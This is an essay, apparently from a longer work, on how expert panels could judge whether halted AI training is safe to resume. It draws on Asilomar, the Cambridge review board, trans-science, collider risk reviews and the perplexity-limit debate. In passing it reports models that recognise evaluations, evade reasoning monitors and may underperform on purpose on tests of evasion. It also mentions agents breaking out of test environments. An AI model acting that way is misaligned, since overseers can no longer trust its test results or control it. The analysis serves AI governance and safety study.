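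In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution about inserting other animal DNA. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. They acknowledged that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated. The pause was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows, everyone observed it.

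About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. The organisers had limited the agenda to whether an altered microbe could accidentally infect a laboratory worker or spread outside, and how laboratories could prevent it. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants at the opening that they would not discuss the ethics of altering human beings or the use of the technique for weapons.

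There were decent reasons for the narrow agenda. The meeting lasted less than four days, and the participants knew a lot about bacteria but had no expertise in arms control or ethics. A treaty banning biological weapons was also about to come into force. But the narrow agenda also suited the biologists, because it left questions they could claim to be the right people to answer, and because many of them feared that Congress would regulate their work if they didn't regulate it themselves. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, and as with Tyndall, it needn't have been dishonest.

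Some scientists objected at the time. Members of the left-wing group Science for the People argued in an open letter to the meeting that researchers with a stake in the work shouldn't decide alone, and that the people most exposed to its risks, including technicians and cleaners, should have a say.

The participants could make progress because the agenda was limited to accidents. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, urged them to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They combined this biological containment with physical barriers and matched both to the estimated danger of each experiment.

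| Estimated risk | Examples of experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into the safest available bacteria | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into weakened bacteria | Gloves, safety cabinets for all transfers, lower air pressure inside the laboratory |
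| High | Creating organisms that could seriously threaten workers or the public | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste |
| Too high for now | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins | Postponement |

The participants had almost no data on how dangerous any of these experiments were. They ranked mammalian DNA as riskier than frog DNA partly because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The 1983 committee would have called the decision to rely on this reasonable guess risk assessment policy. But the participants turned the question "is it safe?" into a scale of precautions that nearly all of them could vote for, and most of the work resumed under these provisional rules.

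In a speech that May, Senator Edward Kennedy commended scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work. But he said they had made public policy in private by imposing and lifting the moratorium on their own.

The NIH committee took more than a year to turn the Asilomar statement into guidelines. Other biologists attacked a draft from the summer of 1975 as too weak, and the committee tightened it. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, then held a public hearing before he issued the final version on 23 June 1976. It set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three grades of biological containment. NIH prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding, so a drug company could legally ignore them.

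The epidemic feared in 1975 never came, and NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years. The two subjects the organisers had set aside, biological weapons and human gene editing, turned out worse. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was then building up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme whose researchers went on to engineer antibiotic-resistant strains of dangerous bacteria. Berg's letter had asked scientists everywhere to postpone such experiments. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

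It would be unfair to blame the organisers for either. No agreement among biologists in California would have stopped a secret Soviet programme, and He Jiankui used a tool that didn't exist until decades later. But if someone had asked the Asilomar participants in 1975 whether recombinant DNA research was safe, they could have said only that laboratories could probably contain the bacteria, because they hadn't examined the risks of weapons or altered humans.

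### The Cambridge review board

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the same research. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second strictest kind, in an old building with a long-standing ant problem. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Ruth Hubbard, a biologist there, opposed the laboratory, but many of their colleagues thought the fears were exaggerated. In July the council asked for a three-month halt to research at P3 and above, which it later extended. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

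The city manager appointed a board of local residents who did no recombinant DNA research, including a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating oil business. He asked them whether the proposed work could harm public health in the city, so here too he had chosen which harm to consider before the inquiry began. The board spent months hearing from both sides, and at one session it had the scientists argue the case as if before a jury.

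In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with extra conditions. Laboratories would have to use weakened bacteria for all P3 work, train their staff, and check the bacteria for contamination and antibiotic resistance. A community representative would join each institution's safety committee, and the city would set up its own biohazards committee. The council put the recommendations into law in February, banned P4 work, and applied the rules to everyone in Cambridge, including the private companies that NIH couldn't regulate.

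The board kept NIH's technical scheme and built on it. It disagreed with the scientists mainly about who could accept the remaining risk. Its members wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". Some scientists had wrongly feared that laypeople would panic or fail to follow the evidence. The arrangement lasted, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

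This fits Jasanoff's account of when advice holds up, since the board had a narrow question and both sides could accept how it worked. The members thought the broader ethical questions deserved a wide public debate and didn't try to settle them.

### Which harms an AI panel would examine

Anyone writing the instructions for a panel on resuming AI training faces the same choice as the Asilomar organisers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release only on those grounds. The proposal covers release rather than training, but a restart panel could easily adopt the same list.

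Much of Amodei's essay is about other harms, including lost jobs and governments or other groups using AI to seize power. He proposes separate remedies for these, such as insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs and accountability rules for autonomous weapons. But a tester could not fail a model for being likely to put millions of people out of work.

A short list has advantages. Testers can measure how well a model hacks, but no test before release can show how it will affect employment. A government that could block models for any reason might use that power to reward its friends, and Amodei wants safeguards against that. A halt is also arguably the wrong tool for unemployment, because taxes and benefits can compensate people for lost wages, while nothing can compensate them for a pandemic.

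The argument is weaker for concentration of power, because the terms of a restart could increase it. Suppose a panel recommends safeguards so expensive that only three companies can afford them. This may be the right advice for preventing cyberattacks and loss of control, but it also gives those companies a government-approved lead over everyone else. A panel whose instructions leave out concentration of power has no reason to mention this.

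Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, start from a longer list of concerns. In the Future of Life Institute press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, Hardin (2026) names economic displacement, lost freedoms, the erosion of dignity and human control, national security risks and possible extinction. But the 2025 statement requires scientific consensus only that development will be done "safely and controllably", which scientists could reach without considering jobs or dignity. Those concerns would probably have to be addressed through the statement's other condition, public buy-in, so it matters a lot how that is measured.

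Neither proposal clearly makes the effect on jobs part of the scientific test. This is fine as long as everyone remembers it when the finding comes out. If a panel examines four risks and a minister then announces that training is safe, people who fear for their jobs will reasonably think that someone has examined that risk too. The panel could prevent some of this confusion by listing, next to its finding, the harms it did not examine and who decided to leave them out.

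Politicians shouldn't write the list on their own either. In 1974 biologists saw the danger of altered bacteria before almost any politician had heard of the technique, and AI researchers may well notice the next danger first. Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* suggests starting points for assessing what nobody yet knows, including how people have framed the problem, who is vulnerable, and how the gains and losses would be distributed. For AI, it would be hard to answer the last of these without considering jobs.

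### Whether expertise is only politics

If people draw the line between science and policy to suit themselves, a safety finding might seem like just the opinion of whoever won the argument. A company could use this reasoning to dismiss a panel that finds training dangerous, and a campaigner could use it to dismiss one that finds training safe.

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, take this problem seriously because their own field helped create it. Sociologists had shown that social factors, as well as evidence and method, help settle scientific disputes. This was a good argument against leaving technical decisions to a closed group of officials and professors, but it gave no reason to limit who else could take part. Collins and Evans think dissolving the distinction between expertise and democracy would be disastrous.

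Collins and Evans base expertise on experience with the specific problem, not on qualifications. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated sheep in the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists paid little attention to the farmers, who knew how the sheep and the hills worked. To Collins and Evans, these farmers were experts without certificates. If London financiers had bought the farms just before the disaster and kept the farmers on as managers, most of the farmers' right to a say as owners would have passed to the financiers, but all the knowledge would have stayed with the farmers. Being affected by a decision and knowing something about it are therefore separate grounds for a right to be heard.

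By the same test, a famous physicist who has never worked on AI has no more technical authority over a restart than any other citizen, while an amateur who has spent two years getting models to break their rules might have quite a lot, even without a degree.

Collins and Evans also respond to the point that politics influences experts. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, scientists argued over phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character, and local politics affected what they thought they saw in the brain. That does not mean they should have consulted the town's politicians about anatomy. People who discover bias in a court try to reduce it, and they can do the same with a scientific panel.

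Inviting the public to judge technical evidence directly can mislead them. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train into a flask of the kind used to transport nuclear waste, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that people who weren't convinced by this wouldn't be convinced by anything. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had taken the wheels off the wagon carrying the flask and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. The wheels could have dug into the ground and made the collision worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask. An AI company could stage a similar demonstration of its model refusing a series of alarming requests, and few viewers would know which requests had been left out.

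The weakest part of the theory is its justification for giving specialists the last word on specialist questions. Collins and Evans say that they like the kind of society that does this, and admit that they have no better argument. Many readers will share the preference, but it won't persuade someone who already distrusts the specialists.

Jasanoff (2003) objected on different grounds in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, arguing that the public's role includes challenging how experts have framed a problem as well as supplying knowledge they lack. The example of the Cambridge board supports her, since its members taught the biologists little about bacteria but made them answer a question about consent that participants at Asilomar had avoided. Collins and Evans partly agree. They write that specialists can't decide alone what to do while a scientific question remains unsettled, because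 they don't have the answer and may not have been asked the questions that worry the public.

They also distinguish sciences that specialists will probably settle in time from those in which the outcome depends on what people do. Whether a given monitor can catch a model that hides its intentions is probably the first kind of question. How many jobs AI will eliminate is the second kind, because it depends on how employers, unions and governments respond. This helps explain why people who design safety tests leave jobs out, but it doesn't make unemployment less harmful.

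If a company reports that its monitors caught 99% of its models' attempts to break the rules, people who have built or beaten such monitors are the best judges of that figure. They can assess whether the attempts were realistic and whether a stronger model would evade the monitors more often, but this expertise gives them no special authority to decide whether other harms should also delay a restart.

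## Estimating the risk of resuming

Besides a monitor's catch rate, a government would want to know what the next model will be able to do, whether that model will behave as its developers intend, and how likely serious harm is before it lifted a halt. These are questions of fact, so experts have a stronger claim to answer them than to settle any other part of the restart decision. As of 2026, experts can show fairly reliably what an existing model can do, but nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe the way an engineer calculates the load that will break a wing.

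### What experts can measure

Testers measure a model's abilities by setting it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because it might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. Assessing a restart is harder still, because the model doesn't exist yet and experts have to predict its abilities from those of earlier models.

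In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers can use the amount of computing power and data to forecast how good it will get at this, but they are much worse at forecasting what it will then be able to do. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) traces part of the problem to the way multiple-choice tests work. A model's score depends on the probability it gives the right answer, which rises fairly smoothly with scale, but also on how it spreads the rest among the wrong answers, which is harder to predict. When OpenAI published a graph of how well its successive models predict text, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity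 As Measure of Intelligence*).

Safeguards are easier to test because they already exist. Testers can plant 3,000 attempts to break the rules and count how many a monitor catches. If it catches all of them, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 attempts of the same kind. But a stronger model may try something that the testers didn't think of. Attacks by hired experts have a similar limitation. The experts can prove that a safeguard has a hole by getting past it, but their failure shows only that they didn't find one in the time they had.

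Whether a model behaves as intended is harder to establish than either its abilities or the strength of its safeguards. A model that behaves well in a test may do so because it is well behaved or because it has recognised the test. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), its published account of how it tested the model, that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects both problems to get worse as models improve, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*

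These tests are still useful because bad behaviour in them is evidence against a model. Researchers can also look for signs that a model recognised a test and discount the results accordingly. But good behaviour is now weaker evidence than it was when models couldn't tell tests from real use, and nobody knows exactly how much weaker.

Researchers could better estimate the risk of resuming if they understood why training produces unwanted behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) says that discussion of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. The paper introduces a way to measure the pressures that training puts on a model, which might eventually let developers predict a bad trait before it appears. That would be very useful to a restart panel, but the work is at an early stage.

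Limited access also restricts what outsiders can establish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Without such access, a panel would depend on figures from the company that wants to resume training.

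### How far experts agree

Some test results need a human grader, and graders differ. For *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three specialists in chemical and biological safety separately scored the same sets of model outputs out of 100. Two gave similar averages, but the third was consistently stricter and averaged roughly ten points lower. *FUSE* therefore had good reason to rely on how the models ranked rather than on their absolute scores. A ranking can show that one model is safer than another, but not that a model has passed, because a pass mark needs an absolute score.

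Experts also disagree about which research would make AI safer. This matters if a halt is to last until some piece of research succeeds. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score proposals for safety experiments written by an AI model. The researchers could revise their scores after discussing their disagreements. Baig and his co-authors kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which people felt strongly confident in their comparisons. Even on these, they estimate that another human researcher would agree with the recorded preference only 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best AI model agreed 60% of the time.

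The 77% probably overstates agreement in the field, since it was measured after discussion and after doubtful cases were removed. But people who disagree about which of two experiments is more promising can still agree about what a completed experiment showed. A panel would be wise to ask for judgments about completed experiments where it can. It should also be suspicious of plans to let AI models do the judging during a halt.

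### Trans-science

Better tests and more careful graders would help with all of this, but no feasible number of tests would be enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-science" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) for such problems, which people can put in scientific terms but science can't answer in practice. His best-known example is the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that regulators at the time accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half a percent. To check this directly at 95% confidence, scientists would need about 8 billion mice, because chance differences between groups would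 otherwise hide such a small increase. At 60% confidence, they would still need 195 million.

Weinberg gave nuclear accidents as another example. To measure a very low rate of catastrophic reactor failure, somebody would have to run perhaps a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Engineers instead list the ways a reactor could fail, estimate how often each valve or pump breaks, and combine the figures into an overall rate. Nobody can be certain that the list is complete.

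An AI catastrophe is harder to sample than either. If the limit is the 0.7% from the earlier example, showing by trial alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance per training run is lower would take about 430 runs without a catastrophe. The first catastrophe might leave no survivors. The runs would also have to be alike. Laboratory mice are much alike, but developers build each frontier model to be more capable than the last, so 430 safe runs with older models would be weak evidence about the next one. Experts also can't combine the failure rates of parts, as reactor engineers do, because nobody has a list of a model's parts with a known failure rate for each.

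Weinberg still regarded such questions as questions of fact. A small dose of radiation has some actual effect on mice, and some guesses about it are better informed than others. But he thought scientists had a duty to tell the public where their science ended, and that the public had a stronger claim to take part in the debate beyond that point. The boundary can move. If researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings, part of the question of loss of control would become ordinary science. Until then, a panel's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is a judgment, even if all its members are experts.

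### When the safety argument is wrong

A panel can still argue, for example, that the model can't do a certain thing, that a monitor would catch it if it tried, and that the chance of catastrophe is therefore one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked what a reader should believe after seeing such a figure.

Their answer is that the figure is not the probability of the catastrophe. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

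P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The experts have supplied only P(X|A), the probability of X given A. The rest of the formula covers the case in which they have made a mistake. Suppose the argument looks excellent, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also only one in 1,000. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

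A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is an optimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide mistakes into wrong theories, wrong models and wrong calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

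For AI the correction matters even when the claimed risk is fairly large, because AI safety arguments are much less reliable than arguments in physics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a panel puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, that its argument has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the argument is flawed. The total is 0.08% plus 1%, or 1.08%, so a run that seemed well within the 0.7% limit exceeds it. If the panel worked for another year and halved its own estimate to 0.05%, the total would only fall to 1.04%, so it would do better to spend that year looking for a flaw in its argument.

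A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 4%. If the 0.1% estimate holds whenever at least one of them is sound, the total risk falls to about 0.3%, which is within the limit. But arguments about AI tend to share assumptions. A model that recognises tests could undermine both a panel's evidence about the model's intentions and its evidence about the monitors.

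Ord and colleagues address the objection that this way of thinking would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that nobody knows of a way in which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. Training a more capable model is different because researchers can describe how it might go wrong. But a panel would also have to estimate the risk of prolonging a halt, and the same correction applies to that estimate.

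The more serious weakness is that P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the best argument that it won't happen is wrong, is close to a guess. The formula cannot supply that number, but it can show when a reassuring figure is too small to believe. It also changes who counts as an expert, since someone who has studied how often safety cases fail may judge P(not A) better than the engineers who wrote the safety case in question.

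### The particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider and newspapers reported fears that the machine might destroy the Earth. One fear was that collisions would create a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that, on some theories, could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger, including Wit Busza, who led an experiment that would use the machine.

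The reviewers relied partly on theory, which gave them strong reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not form. They also relied on evidence from cosmic rays, which have hit the Moon for billions of years at energies at least as high as the collider's without destroying it. Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, used a more elaborate version of the cosmic ray argument to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

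Ord and colleagues point out that that paper takes around 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated yearly risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the paper's argument, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in it. The survival of the Earth is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

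The physicist Adrian Kent made a different criticism in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004). He multiplied the probabilities by the number of people who would die to get expected deaths. Over ten years of operation, the limit set by Dar and his colleagues comes to two in 100 million. With six billion people alive, that allows for 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious of the Brookhaven reviewers' cosmic ray limits allows for 60,000. Kent did not claim that the machine would kill anyone, and he acknowledged that the reviewers also had a theoretical case. He objected that physicists had called these limits reassuring without comparing them with the risks that society accepts elsewhere, which is a question of acceptable risk rather than physics. He also found that different versions of the papers misstated some of the probabilities.

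CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, did better in 2008 with its review of the Large Hadron Collider. Critics feared that the machine would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wrote the main study of that danger, with arguments ordered so that each would hold if the previous one failed. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If they lost their charge as well, any black hole able to swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

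Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they gave no probability. Mangano later put it at less than one in 10^40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That number can't be taken literally, because the chance that several good physicists all overlooked something is vastly greater. Ord and colleagues called the review's thoroughness "commendable" but did not think the review should be the final word. They wanted people from outside theoretical physics to estimate how likely the argument was to be wrong.

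The Earth's survival since the collider started in September 2008 is only weak evidence about the quality of the review, because a machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the planet would almost certainly have left it intact as well.

A panel on AI would be in a much weaker position than CERN's. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions harmlessly for billions of years, but frontier training has no comparable record, and the theory is far less developed. The panel would have one advantage, which is that AI systems have small accidents. Ord and colleagues suggest checking an estimate of a rare disaster against the smaller, more common ones that the same reasoning predicts. If a panel's argument implied that agents would almost never break out of a test environment, the events at Hugging Face would count heavily against it.

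### Forecasts of catastrophe

When direct evidence runs out, people ask experts to estimate the risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median researcher put the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

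Ezra Karger and colleagues studied whether discussion would bring such estimates closer together. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), they describe a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These figures cover everything that might happen in the century, so they aren't directly comparable with the risk of a single restart. But if estimates of that risk differed as much, they could easily fall on opposite sides of a 0.7% limit.

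Track records do little to show which group to trust on extinction risk. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked its short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which one did. This favours the specialists a little, but people who did well on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others. The surveys also predate the models and incidents of 2026.

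The UN panel declined to give a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues against this by comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against its launch in 1986 had no large trials to draw on either. On this view, rough and disputed estimates are all anyone has when a choice can't be avoided, and doing nothing is one of the choices. That seems right for a restart, provided the panel reports the full range of estimates. An average of 3% and 0.38% would match almost nobody's opinion, and it would hide the fact that the government has to choose whom to believe.

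### The dispute over a yardstick

In late 2026, the two leading developers disagreed in public even about how to measure a model's general ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that all developers should report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its perplexity is low if it tends to give a high probability to the piece that actually follows. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely continuations. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's figure was close to 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and has dropped below 0.8 in the company's latest models.

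Pachocki wants developers to promise not to go below a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. He expects major new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. He did not say where the first limit should be. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that developers already record. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has also remained useful while many tests of ability have become obsolete.

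Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, using scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

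| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower means better prediction) | Score for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. According to Kaplan, loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. A panel deciding whether training can resume needs an upper bound, because it has to know that a model will not be more dangerous than expected.

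Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, explains that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse while the model stays just as able, at almost no cost. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

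How much a limit would slow progress is partly an empirical question. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. He found that ability among models with equal perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the same held at the leading companies, which he doubts anyone can assume, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

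These arguments are technical, but their outcome would help some companies and hurt others. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim points out that this lowers Anthropic's perplexity per token, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees quickly replied that this would be easy to correct, and it probably would be, for instance by scoring every model per word on the same text. But someone would have to choose that text, and a model trained mainly on Chinese would predict English badly, so on an English sample it would look less advanced and could keep training for longer. A limit on pretraining alone would likewise favour whichever company is best at reinforcement learning.

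This problem has already arisen in law. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that American, European, British and Chinese rules for advanced AI largely rested on the assumption that progress comes from ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. Once a measure is in a law or treaty, companies that benefit from it have a reason to defend it even after it stops tracking the danger.

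Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept most criticisms of a perplexity limit but still think it would be worth having. They would want outside auditors to read the training code, because some attempts to game the limit would be obvious and others open to honest dispute. They also worry that if companies keep inventing better training methods but the limit stops them from using those methods in full, the unused progress will build up and abilities could jump when the limit is lifted. A panel that used the last model before the halt to estimate the risk of resuming would then fail to account for the progress built up since.

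Kaplan's alternative is to track loss alongside three other measures: overall ability after all training, how well models can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This covers more of what matters than perplexity alone, but it is harder to check and gives a panel more to argue about. Someone has to choose the tests that make up the ability score, a model that recognises a test of evasion may underperform on it, and one measure may improve while another worsens.

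The two companies' measures track how capable models are, or how fast they are improving. This makes them better suited to deciding when to stop, and neither would show that training is safe to resume. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that he doesn't expect anyone to find a way soon.

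## How much evidence is enough to call training safe

An official deciding whether to lift a halt will never have proof that the next training run is safe. She may have thousands of clean test results, a few worrying incidents and a panel's best judgment, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can make that kind of decision without making a moral judgment. They call the problem inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

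### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make ethical judgments while doing science, and not only when they choose what to study or how to use the results. His premise was that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

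Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Almost everyone would demand more confidence about the drug. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wasn't sure they had ever consciously framed the question that way.

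Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus, which a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the batch safe, her standard may be too low for the children. If she applies the strictest standard, the vet throws away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey thought she should tell both of them the probability that the batch is free of active virus and let each decide whether to use it.

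The same applies to AI. Suppose researchers are 99% sure that a new model can't break out of its test environment. That may be enough for a short experiment on computers with no internet connection, but far too little for a large training run whose model will be used in hospitals and banks. A panel can inform both decisions by reporting the 99% figure, but if it reports only that training is "safe", it will be wrong about at least one of them.

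Rudner answered this objection in 1953. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting another hypothesis, namely that its probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted Rudner's point among the weightiest objections to his own view. Rudner's answer seems too quick when applied to individuals, who can be fairly sure of something without first accepting a theory about how sure they are. It has more force when applied to a panel, whose members have to agree on a figure, decide that they have done enough work to publish it, and sign the report.

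Jeffrey's division of labour works for an official who needs a yes or a no if the panel can supply a probability and the official has chosen a threshold to compare it with, but neither is guaranteed. Rudner's argument also leaves open who should make the value judgment. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, but that can be the official rather than the scientists.

### Value judgments inside the estimate

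A better objection to Jeffrey is that value judgments affect the probability before it reaches the official. Douglas (2000) argues this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. In the most influential study, published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers. A pathologist working for the EPA reread the slides in 1980, and seven more reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Douglas compares the numbers of female rats in which they found liver tumours.

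| Daily dose per kilogram of body weight | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 nanogram | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 nanograms | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 nanograms | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

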